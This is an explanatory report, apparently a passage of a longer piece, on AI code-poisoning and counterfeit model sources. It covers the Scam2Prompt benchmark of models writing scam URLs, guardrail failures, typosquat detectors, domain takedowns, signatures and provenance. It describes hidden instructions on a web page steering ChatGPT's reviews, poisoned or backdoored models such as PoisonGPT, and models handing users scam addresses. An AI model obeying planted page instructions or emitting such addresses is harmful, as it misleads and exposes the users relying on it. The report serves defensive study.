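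CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* reports Yu's own observation that the domain was only two months old, which puts its registration in about September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the training data of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, ended in November 2023, and an update on 29 January 2025 extended it only to June 2024. Both dates are before the registration, so neither version's training data could have included a page on that domain.

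A live search is a much better explanation. ChatGPT's search feature launched on 31 October 2024, three weeks before the theft, according to ScriptByAI's *Timeline of ChatGPT*. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's article, a screenshot of the conversation shows a "sources" section, a sign that ChatGPT had searched the web. A search could easily have found the counterfeit's documentation, because it advertised a way to buy pump.fun tokens on Solana, almost exactly what the trader had asked for.

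Evershed (2024), in *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*, also treats the theft as an example of the risks of combining search with language models. Evershed's test for the Guardian used a fake product page for a camera. Hidden instructions on the page to review the camera favourably changed ChatGPT's answer, although they had never been in the training data. When the page contained them, ChatGPT's assessment was always entirely positive, even if the page also included bad reviews.

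Some uncertainty remains because BornCity's *ChatGPT* (2024) calls the model only "ChatGPT 4.0", and a company may fine-tune a model on material newer than its published cut-off. ChatGPT could also have invented the address, but it would have to have happened to produce a two-month-old domain that an attacker was promoting for the same task.

Chen and colleagues present the theft as the motivation for their study, but it probably involved malicious content from a search engine, which they exclude. Their main experiment tested what models write without searching.

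### Turning scam pages into coding requests

Chen and colleagues started with two public lists of scam addresses, with 187,555 and 119,828 entries. Only 28,570 of the pages were still online and readable. A language model read the visible text of each page and wrote short programming tasks related to it. The researchers told it to use several of the page's keywords and to write the prompts most likely to lead another model to that page. One task was to automate check-in for an international flight through "Skyroutez".

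Three models wrote 265,114 tasks in this way. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote a program for nearly every task. The team extracted the web addresses from each program and checked them with three detectors (Google Safe Browsing, ChainPatrol and SecLookup). A program counted as malicious if any detector flagged any of its addresses. This rule catches more scams than requiring the detectors to agree, but it also includes the false alarms of all three.

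On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the task and which wrote the program. The average gives all 12 pairs of models equal weight. Across all programs combined, 43,813 of 1,056,132 contained a malicious address, or 4.15%.

Neither figure measures the risk to an ordinary programmer, because every task came from a scam page. Of the 3,150 tasks for which all four models wrote malicious programs, 1,991 (63%) contained a known scam address. A model that copies an address from the user's request has failed to spot a scam, but it hasn't recalled the address from its training.

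### What does the 47.3% measure?

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues made a benchmark called Innoc2Scam-bench from a smaller set of the hardest tasks. They took the 1,159 tasks that had fooled all four models without naming a scam address, and added a random 400 of those that did name one. Three reviewers then removed 182 that were not really coding requests, such as requests to summarize a website. The team gave the remaining 1,377 tasks to seven models released in 2025.

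| Model | Tasks refused | Malicious programs, share of all tasks | Malicious programs, share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1.3% | 43.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 0.9% | 47.3% | 47.9% |

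(*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) gives 1,559 tasks and a range of 12.7% to 43.8%, apparently from an earlier version of the benchmark.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused many tasks. On the 637 tasks that all seven models completed, it wrote malicious programs 22.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for GPT-5, a difference that could be due to chance.

The range of 12.9% to 47.3% is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose only tasks that all four earlier models had failed, which were 1.2% of the original set. If a new model failed 47.3% of those tasks and no others, its failure rate on the original set would be about 0.6%. The real rate is probably higher, but the benchmark can't show by how much. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of what developers normally encounter.

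GPT-4o's results show how unstable such a selection can be. The team chose only tasks that GPT-4o had failed, 1,377 in all. In a new test in November 2025, two months after the main evaluation, it failed 50.0% of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Its answers may instead vary from run to run, in which case tasks chosen after a single failure will include some that it usually handles safely.

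The detectors may also have changed. GPT-4o's failure rate fell to 48.8% on tasks that named the scam address, which it could have copied. Some of those addresses may no longer have been on the detectors' lists.

The slides for Chen and colleagues' 2026 conference talk still cover only the seven models from 2025. Since GPT-4o's failure rate halved within two months, the table may be a poor guide to newer models.

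### Does agreement between models point to shared training data?

The first four models often wrote different full addresses on the same malicious domains. They shared only 1,119 full addresses but 2,029 domains, which made up nearly 60% of the average model's malicious domains. Chen and colleagues conclude that the companies had collected the same scams from the public web.

But the models had also received the same requests, which often named the same services. Each model could add a common ending to a service's name and then guess the rest of the address differently. The models would then agree on many domains but fewer full addresses, even if none of them had seen the scam page.

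The study's worked example fits this explanation. The researchers started from a page at yomixio[.]com, and the resulting task was to write a program that used the API of "YoMix[.]IO", a brand name that is also a domain name. All four models wrote addresses at yomix[.]io. Three put "api" before the domain and one put it after. The researchers note that this domain differs from the one they started with, but the models could have taken it from the task. Grok Code Fast 1 later gave the same domain with the comment "Assumed API base URL", which suggests the address was a guess.

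Copying addresses from the task can't explain all the results, because six of the seven newer models failed more often on tasks that didn't contain a scam address than on those that did. But most tasks without an address still contained the scam's name, so the models could have guessed the address from it.

On tasks that didn't include a scam address, the seven models produced 1,853 malicious domains, 1,105 of which weren't on the researchers' original lists. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, has confirmed 62 domains that the project reported and added them to its blocklist. These discoveries are useful regardless of where the models got the names.

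Chen and colleagues also infer that the newly found sites had probably been active for more than a year, because the training data of the first four models ended by August 2024. This follows only if the models remembered the addresses. If the models built the addresses from brand names, the sites could be much newer. Registration dates could settle this for many of the domains, but *Scam2Prompt* doesn't compare them with the training cut-offs.

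A test of three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model is equally inconclusive. Larger models can generally memorise more, so they might recall more scam addresses. On the 1,035 tasks without an address, the version with 12 billion weights wrote 416 malicious programs and the version with 4 billion wrote 324. However, across the whole benchmark, the smaller model wrote 109 fewer programs containing any web address, which alone could account for the 92 fewer malicious ones.

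### How to tell memory from invention

A model can memorise a malicious address, find it through a live search or invent it. It may invent the address before anyone registers the domain, as with phantom domains. Registration dates and a few other checks can help to tell these cases apart.

| Origin | When the domain was registered | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Before the training cut-off | The model gives the address with search turned off, and the request offers no clue to it |
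| Found by search | Before the answer, possibly after the cut-off | The page appears in the search log or list of sources |
| Invented | At any time, or never | The address follows from a name in the request, and the model treats made-up names the same way |

A model almost certainly didn't memorise a domain that was first registered after the model's training cut-off. If the domain was registered earlier, the model may have memorised it or guessed it. A researcher could test whether the model can guess such an address by replacing the scam's name in the prompt with a made-up one. If the model gives the made-up company an address of the same form, it could have produced the scam's address without memorising it.

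When a model gives a scam page's domain, the strength of the evidence that it has read the page depends mainly on how hard the domain is to guess. As an invented example, suppose a model that has read the page gives the domain in 80% of answers. If a model that has never seen the page would guess the domain in 40% of answers, the first model is only twice as likely to produce it. If the domain contains an arbitrary string that the second model would guess once in 10,000 answers, the first is 8,000 times as likely to produce it. The domain yomix[.]io is clearly easy to guess when the request already contains the name.

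The most direct check is to search the training data for the address. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because their makers don't publish the training data, but they could do it for an open model with a public corpus. They could also train two copies of a small model, one with the scam pages and one without, and compare the addresses each produces.

Large models have very likely memorised some scam addresses, because scam pages are on the open web and hostile text from other sites has already passed the filters of at least one public corpus. But *Scam2Prompt* doesn't show how much of its 4.24% comes from memory. A memorised address also wouldn't prove deliberate data poisoning, since many scammers write their pages for human victims and a crawler may collect them by accident.

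### Why do safety filters miss these addresses?

Guardrails are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful material. Chen and colleagues tested three of them on the malicious programs from the seven newer models. They added scam APIs to the list of unsafe content for Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, running the safety model Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, but it still flagged only 8 of 3,441 programs. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged none of 3,452. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged the most, 291 of 3,452 (8.4%).

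These filters check text for harmful content, but a program that connects to a counterfeit service can look almost identical to one that connects to a real service. To tell them apart, a filter needs data on who runs the address.

The team also gave GPT-4o a web search tool and told it to check the safety of every address in its code. This reduced its failure rate on the benchmark from 50.0% to 29.4%. GPT-4o rejected 208 of the 1,377 tasks as unsafe. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing about the address or returned pages that didn't clearly identify it as a scam. In others, GPT-4o found evidence of a scam but didn't refuse the task. Search can also introduce a counterfeit address, as it probably did in the Solana case.

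Chen and colleagues recommend running every address in generated code through scam detectors before the user receives the code. That should stop nearly all the malicious programs in their benchmark, but only because they used the same detectors to label programs as malicious. The check might not have prevented the Solana theft, because the detectors may not have listed solanaapis[.]com at the time.

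## How are counterfeit sources found, and how can a download be checked?

Scam detectors can block an address only after someone has found it. Companies therefore watch for names like their own, and developers can check where a file came from before they use it.

### Watching new registrations

Most new domains leave public traces. Registries for endings such as .com share their zone files with researchers and security companies, who can find new names by comparing today's file with yesterday's. When a site obtains the certificate behind the browser's padlock, the issuer normally enters the domain in a public log. A monitoring program checks whether each new name contains the brand or is on a watch list, such as the 476 one-error variants of "claude". The list can also include phantom domains, which gave 18 to 51 days' warning in Unit 42's examples.

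Many registries for country endings keep their zone files private. This matters for AI companies because .ai is Anguilla's country ending. Defenders looking for names such as cloude[.]ai may have to rely on certificate logs.

A company can also register look-alikes itself. If each name cost $10 a year, buying "claude" and its one-error variants under ten domain endings would cost about $48,000 a year. Buying a few of the most likely variants and watching for the rest is more sensible.

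### Taking a domain down

The easiest remedy is to complain to the company hosting the site or to the domain's registrar. The host can remove the site, and the registrar or registry can suspend the name so it no longer resolves. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act on well-documented reports of phishing, malware and a few related abuses. A site that offers a poisoned dataset, with no malware or fake login form, may not fit these categories.

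Domains often stay active even after they are identified as abusive. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies domain abuse, examined 76,892 .loan names that security companies had put on blocklists. Only 7.2% disappeared from the zone file before their first anniversary. Interisle used registration patterns to link nearly 32,000 more .loan names to the same abuse, and none had been suspended by September 2025.

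If complaints fail, a trademark owner can use the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), an international procedure that covers .com, .ai and many other endings. The owner has to prove three things:

1. The domain is identical or confusingly similar to the owner's trademark.
2. Its holder has no right to it or legitimate interest in it.
3. The holder registered it and is using it in bad faith.

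A panel can cancel the domain or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it can't award damages. The largest provider of panels is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO charges $1,500 for one panelist to decide a complaint about one to five domain names, not including the owner's legal costs. A case usually takes about 60 days, according to *WIPO doubles the speed of UDRP cases* (Murphy, 2026). In March 2026 WIPO introduced a $4,000 service in which it promises a decision within a month. The process can't go much faster because the rules give the domain's holder 20 days to respond.

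### The case of anthropicsearch[.]com

Someone registered anthropicsearch[.]com on 26 January 2025 and used it for a copy of Anthropic's website. According to WIPO's *Anthropic, PBC v. Host Master, Njalla Okta LLC* (2026), Anthropic filed its complaint on 12 December 2025. The holder didn't respond, and on 19 January 2026 the panelist ordered the domain's transfer.

The procedure took 38 days, but the domain had already existed for 320 days before Anthropic complained. The decision doesn't give the dates when the copy went online or when Anthropic discovered it, so the delay may have had several causes. The copy was still online on the day of the decision. A registrar normally waits ten business days before transferring a domain, in case the holder goes to court.

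The panelist called the holder, Njalla, a "serial cybersquatter", citing at least fifty other abusive registrations. But Njalla registers domains in its own name for customers who want to remain anonymous, so many different people may have been behind those registrations. The decision doesn't mention malware, a model or a dataset.

An earlier dispute, *Anthropic, PBC v. Muhammad Ahmad* (2024), was decided faster. A panelist at Forum, an American provider, ordered the transfer of claudeai[.]pro 25 days after the complaint. The site could be mistaken for Anthropic's and carried advertisements. The domain's holder had asked Anthropic for $40,000, claiming that someone else had offered $35,000.

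The UDRP is too slow and expensive to handle large-scale abuse. WIPO handled about 6,200 domain cases in 2025, a record. Security companies have already blocklisted 8.5 million of the domains registered that year, more than 1,300 for every case. The procedure is most useful for recovering a name that would remain dangerous for years.

### Why do reputation lists miss new domains?

A reputation list contains domains that someone has linked to harm through evidence such as a victim's report, a spam message or a scan that finds malware. On its first day, a domain may have no visitors to report it and no website to scan, so the list can miss it.

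Interisle found that 2.32 million domains created in 2024 first appeared on blocklists between June and December 2025, at least five months after their registration. Some of their owners had probably left them unused on purpose, because many security systems distrust very new domains. Other domains never appear on blocklists. The FBI published more than 332,000 domains connected with FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to online fraudsters, and only 56.6% appeared on the lists that Interisle monitored.

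Interisle didn't measure what proportion of malicious domains the lists catch on their first day. Mashood and Nabeel found a median delay of 60 days, which suggests that the proportion is low.

Blocking all new domains would avoid the delay but would also block many legitimate ones. Interisle estimates that malicious buyers accounted for 10% to 20% of the 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings, which exclude country endings such as .ai. The lower figure counts domains already on blocklists, while the higher one is a projection that includes domains the lists have missed. Even if the projection is right, four out of five blocked domains would be legitimate.

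### Finding confusing names on hubs and registries

The operator of a model hub or package registry can compare each new name with popular existing ones before anyone reports a problem. The simplest measure of similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another.

| Real namespace | Imitation | Edit distance, ignoring capitals |
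|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | EleuterAI | 1 |
| TheBloke | TheBlock | 2 |
| openai | Open-OSS | 4 |
| meta-llama | facebook-llama | 7 |

A detector that flags names within two edits of a real one would find EleuterAI and TheBlock but miss the namespace of the counterfeit Privacy Filter. Allowing four edits would catch it, but would also match any two four-letter names. Edit distance is even less useful for "facebook-llama", which misleads because Facebook is Meta's former name.

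*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that works in three steps. It first lists popular packages and models, which attackers are most likely to imitate. It then looks for names that are within two edits of a listed name or have a similar embedding (a list of numbers that represents a name's parts and their associations). Finally, it examines the metadata of each package it finds, such as the description, maintainers and version history. A package is probably legitimate if it has a clearly different purpose from the original or the same maintainers.

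The detector looks for threats before they contain malware. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and found that 32 of them (13.3%) received malware five or more days after release. The templates in Mir2k's models also became malicious several days after upload.

Names and metadata can't establish whether a package is harmful. *AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also checks the package's content. It compares the suspicious package's size, file list, required libraries and code with those of the package it probably imitates. A program that steals passwords, for example, is likely to be much smaller than the large library it imitates.

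### How accurate are the detectors?

Both teams used one collection of known attacks and harmless packages with similar names, and a harder collection of cases that security analysts had reviewed. The table gives each team's results for its own detector. "Threats" include packages that contained no malware but appeared to be imitations made with bad intent.

| Detector | Test cases | Threats caught | Harmless packages flagged |
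|---|---|---|---|
| ConfuGuard | Known attacks | 80% | 16% |
| AgentGuard | Known attacks | 92% | 5% |
| ConfuGuard | Analysts' cases | 84% | 52% |
| AgentGuard | Analysts' cases, larger set | 64% | 14% |

On the analysts' cases, AgentGuard raised far fewer false alarms but missed more threats. Of the packages it flagged in these cases, 63% were threats, compared with 98% on the known attacks. The known attacks are probably easier to detect because many were obvious enough that someone had already caught them.

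Jiang and colleagues report that metadata reduced false positives from 77% to 13%, but the two percentages measure different things. The 77% is the share of packages that were harmless in a sample flagged by an older detector for their names. The 13% is 72 false alarms divided by 543 packages, although only 463 packages in the test were harmless. Dividing by 463 gives the 16% in the table.

Li and colleagues' comparison with ConfuGuard has a similar problem. In their test on 633 threats and 1,704 harmless packages, ConfuGuard supposedly caught 53% of the threats and cleared 51% of the harmless packages. At those rates, 29% of its alarms would be correct, but they report 55%. AgentGuard may still be better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

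In ConfuGuard's first three months of use at a security company, analysts reviewed 1,561 packages and confirmed 301 as threats, 63 of them malware. They labelled the other 1,260 as false positives, partly because bad intent is hard to confirm when a package contains no malware. Another 37,266 alerts were still waiting for review. One of the security company's own customers complained of damage to its reputation after its package was wrongly flagged.

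Attackers can also fake metadata. When Li and colleagues simulated this on the analysts' cases, AgentGuard caught 43% of threats, down from 64%. A version that ignored the easily faked metadata caught 61% with or without the attack.

ConfuGuard covers Hugging Face, but AgentGuard doesn't. AgentGuard's content checks would need changes to work well on models, because an altered copy can have the same files as the original and be almost exactly the same size. Those similarities could make a model like PoisonGPT look more legitimate.

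### What would a 1% error rate mean for a model hub?

On a hub with three million models, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise about 30,000 false alarms. If each took five minutes to review, one person would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

Most of that time would be wasted if counterfeits were rare. Suppose the hub contains 500 of them, about as many as the 2025 survey of Hugging Face names would suggest, and the detector catches 90%. It would find 450 counterfeits among about 30,450 alarms, so 1.5% of the alarms would be correct. If there were only five counterfeits, as in Malspark's scan, the detector would find four or five among about 30,000 alarms. With 500 counterfeits, the error rate would have to be about 0.015% for half of the alarms to be correct.

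Comparing names first keeps the number of false alarms manageable. At the survey's rates, the hub would have about 4,600 confusing names, roughly 4,100 of them harmless. If ConfuGuard's metadata check wrongly flagged 16% of those, it would raise about 650 false alarms instead of 30,000. The real number of false alarms would be higher, because the survey compared models with only the 100 most popular ones. A name search would miss malicious models with original names, such as Mir2k's.

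### Checking where a download came from

A developer can make six checks before using a download. None of them covers every way in which the three harms can arise.

| Check | Malware | Altered weights | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisation | Stops impostors | Stops impostors | Stops impostors |
| Pinned version | Stops later changes | Stops later changes | Stops later changes |
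| Hash from the real publisher | Stops changed files | Stops changed files | Stops changed files |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Stops changed files and impostors | Stops changed files and impostors | Stops changed files and impostors |
| Format that can't run code | Stops code that runs on loading | No protection | No protection |
| Provenance record | Little protection | Helps to trace the original | Helps to trace the data |

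In this table, "poisoned data" means a dataset the developer downloads. If an honest company has already trained its model on bad data, the company's genuine file will pass the first five checks.

The developer should first confirm that the namespace belongs to the right organisation, preferably by following a link from the organisation's own website. A hub can help by marking organisations whose identity it has verified. In March 2024, anyone could create a Hugging Face organisation under any unused name, according to *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, by a security researcher who writes as 5stars217. The researcher set up organisations named after companies, and employees of those companies asked to join. They could then upload their own models to an account the researcher controlled.

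5stars217 suggested requiring an email address at the company's domain. This would have stopped the researcher's impersonation, but someone who owns a look-alike domain could still verify an organisation whose name has the same misspelling. A verification mark also doesn't help if an attacker has broken into the genuine account.

Pinning protects against changes made after the developer chose a version. If a stranger takes over an abandoned account name, as in the DentalAI example, the new repository will not contain that version, so the download fails instead of delivering the stranger's model.

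But pinning preserves whatever was in the chosen version. Someone who pinned an early version of one of Mir2k's models would still have received the hidden Windows program. Pinning a software library can also preserve a security flaw that its makers have since fixed. If a dataset is a list of links, pinning it keeps only the list unchanged, so each image still needs its own hash.

A hash check is useful only if the published hash comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker can post a counterfeit file's hash on the counterfeit's own page. A match would then show only that the counterfeit downloaded without errors.

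### What does a digital signature prove?

A publisher digitally signs a file's hash with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In RSA, a widely known method, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key includes a third, *d*. The signature for a hash *h* is *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The signature is valid if *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals *h*.

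Suppose the real publisher has *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and the genuine model's hash is 4. The publisher's signature is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. A downloader calculates 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, the file's hash, so the signature matches the file. Real keys and hashes are much longer, and some signatures use other mathematics, but the principle is the same.

An attacker now alters the weights, which changes the hash to 9. The attacker doesn't know the publisher's private key but can create another key pair, with *n* = 35, *e* = 5 and *d* = 5. Signing the new hash with this private key gives 9⁵ mod 35 = 4.

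| Public key used to check the altered file | Calculation | Expected hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's | 4⁵ mod 35 = 9 | 9 | Valid |
| Real publisher's | 4³ mod 33 = 31 | 9 | Invalid |

The altered model therefore has a valid signature, but from the wrong publisher. A program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the counterfeit. It also has to check that the signing key belongs to the publisher the developer intended to trust.

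The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a tool for signing models in 2025. The tool calculates a hash for each file in a model and signs the list of hashes. The signature covers templates and settings as well as weights, so changing any signed file makes the check fail. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online identity, such as an email address, and records it in a public log.

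The developer still has to tell the tool which identity to expect. The owner of a look-alike domain could sign a model through Sigstore with an email address at that domain, and the signature would be valid for that address. A developer who copied the expected identity from the counterfeit's model card would notice nothing wrong. Signing therefore works best when a company's software already contains a list of approved publishers.

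### File formats that can't run code

Safetensors stores a model's weights as numbers with a short description, and loading the file doesn't run any code from it. This stops malware of the kind hidden in pickle files, but it doesn't stop someone from altering the weights to add a false fact or a backdoor. PoisonGPT would still have named Gagarin as the first person on the moon if it had been saved as Safetensors. The format also doesn't protect a developer who runs a separate Python script from the same repository.

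Other formats are less safe than advertised. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined Keras, a popular toolkit for building models, and Skops, a format for sharing simpler ones. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format that can't run by itself. But the loading software turns that text into working parts of a program, and the team found six flaws that let a malicious file run code while loading. The developers fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code", and that loading an untrusted one is like running an untrusted program.

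Hugging Face's scanners didn't reliably catch files exploiting these flaws. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded one example file for each flaw. Three files received the label "Unsafe", one never received a final label, and two received the label "Safe", apparently because none of the scanners supported the Skops format. The scanners also marked harmless Keras models as "Unsafe" if they contained a type of component that can hold code.

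A reassuring name can make developers less careful. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people who had shared or loaded models a line of code for opening a Keras file. When "safe mode" was off, 44 worried that the file might run malicious code, compared with only 8 when it was on. The researchers recruited their small sample partly through social media, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. When they reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team replied that it didn't consider safe mode reliable enough to serve as a security boundary.

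Datasets can also come with scripts that run on the user's computer. Digregorio and colleagues cite three months of Hugging Face monitoring that found 91 malicious models and several datasets with malicious scripts. Storing a dataset as plain tables avoids this danger, but the tables can still contain poisoned examples.

### Provenance records

A provenance record lists what went into a model or dataset. For a model, it might give the base model, the training datasets and the training program, with a hash for each. If the publisher signs the record, nobody else can change it unnoticed.

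Suppose a company downloads a model with a record that lists the three datasets used to train it and their hashes. A month later, researchers discover that one of the datasets was counterfeit. The company can compare hashes and learn within minutes that its model is affected. Without the record, it might have to test for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

A provenance record doesn't prove that the listed data was good or that the publisher listed everything. A developer who unknowingly trained on answers from a dishonest reseller would record the advertised model's name. Provenance records are therefore more useful for finding affected models after a bad source is discovered than for preventing the initial poisoning.

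### What do governments ask for, and what do developers do?

The May 2025 guidance on AI data security from the NSA, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners recommends most of these checks. The agencies advise organisations to check hashes, get data from reliable sources and record where it came from. The original data should carry a digital signature, and whoever revises it should sign the new version. The agencies recommend signature methods that would resist future quantum computers.

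Before training, organisations should also check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material. Those who use another company's model should ask its developer for assurances about the training data, including that it contained no data known to be compromised. A hash can't detect compromised training data, but the assurance is only as reliable as the developer's own checks. The guidance isn't binding on private companies.

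Studies of models by Nguyen and colleagues and of datasets by Carlini and colleagues suggest that many developers skip even the simple checks. Neither study measured the use of signatures or pinned versions.

Developers are also slow to install security fixes. After Keras fixed the first of the flaws, Digregorio and colleagues found that people still downloaded versions from 2023 more often than most newer ones. Some of those downloads probably came from automated systems pinned to an old version, which keep installing it until someone changes the setting.
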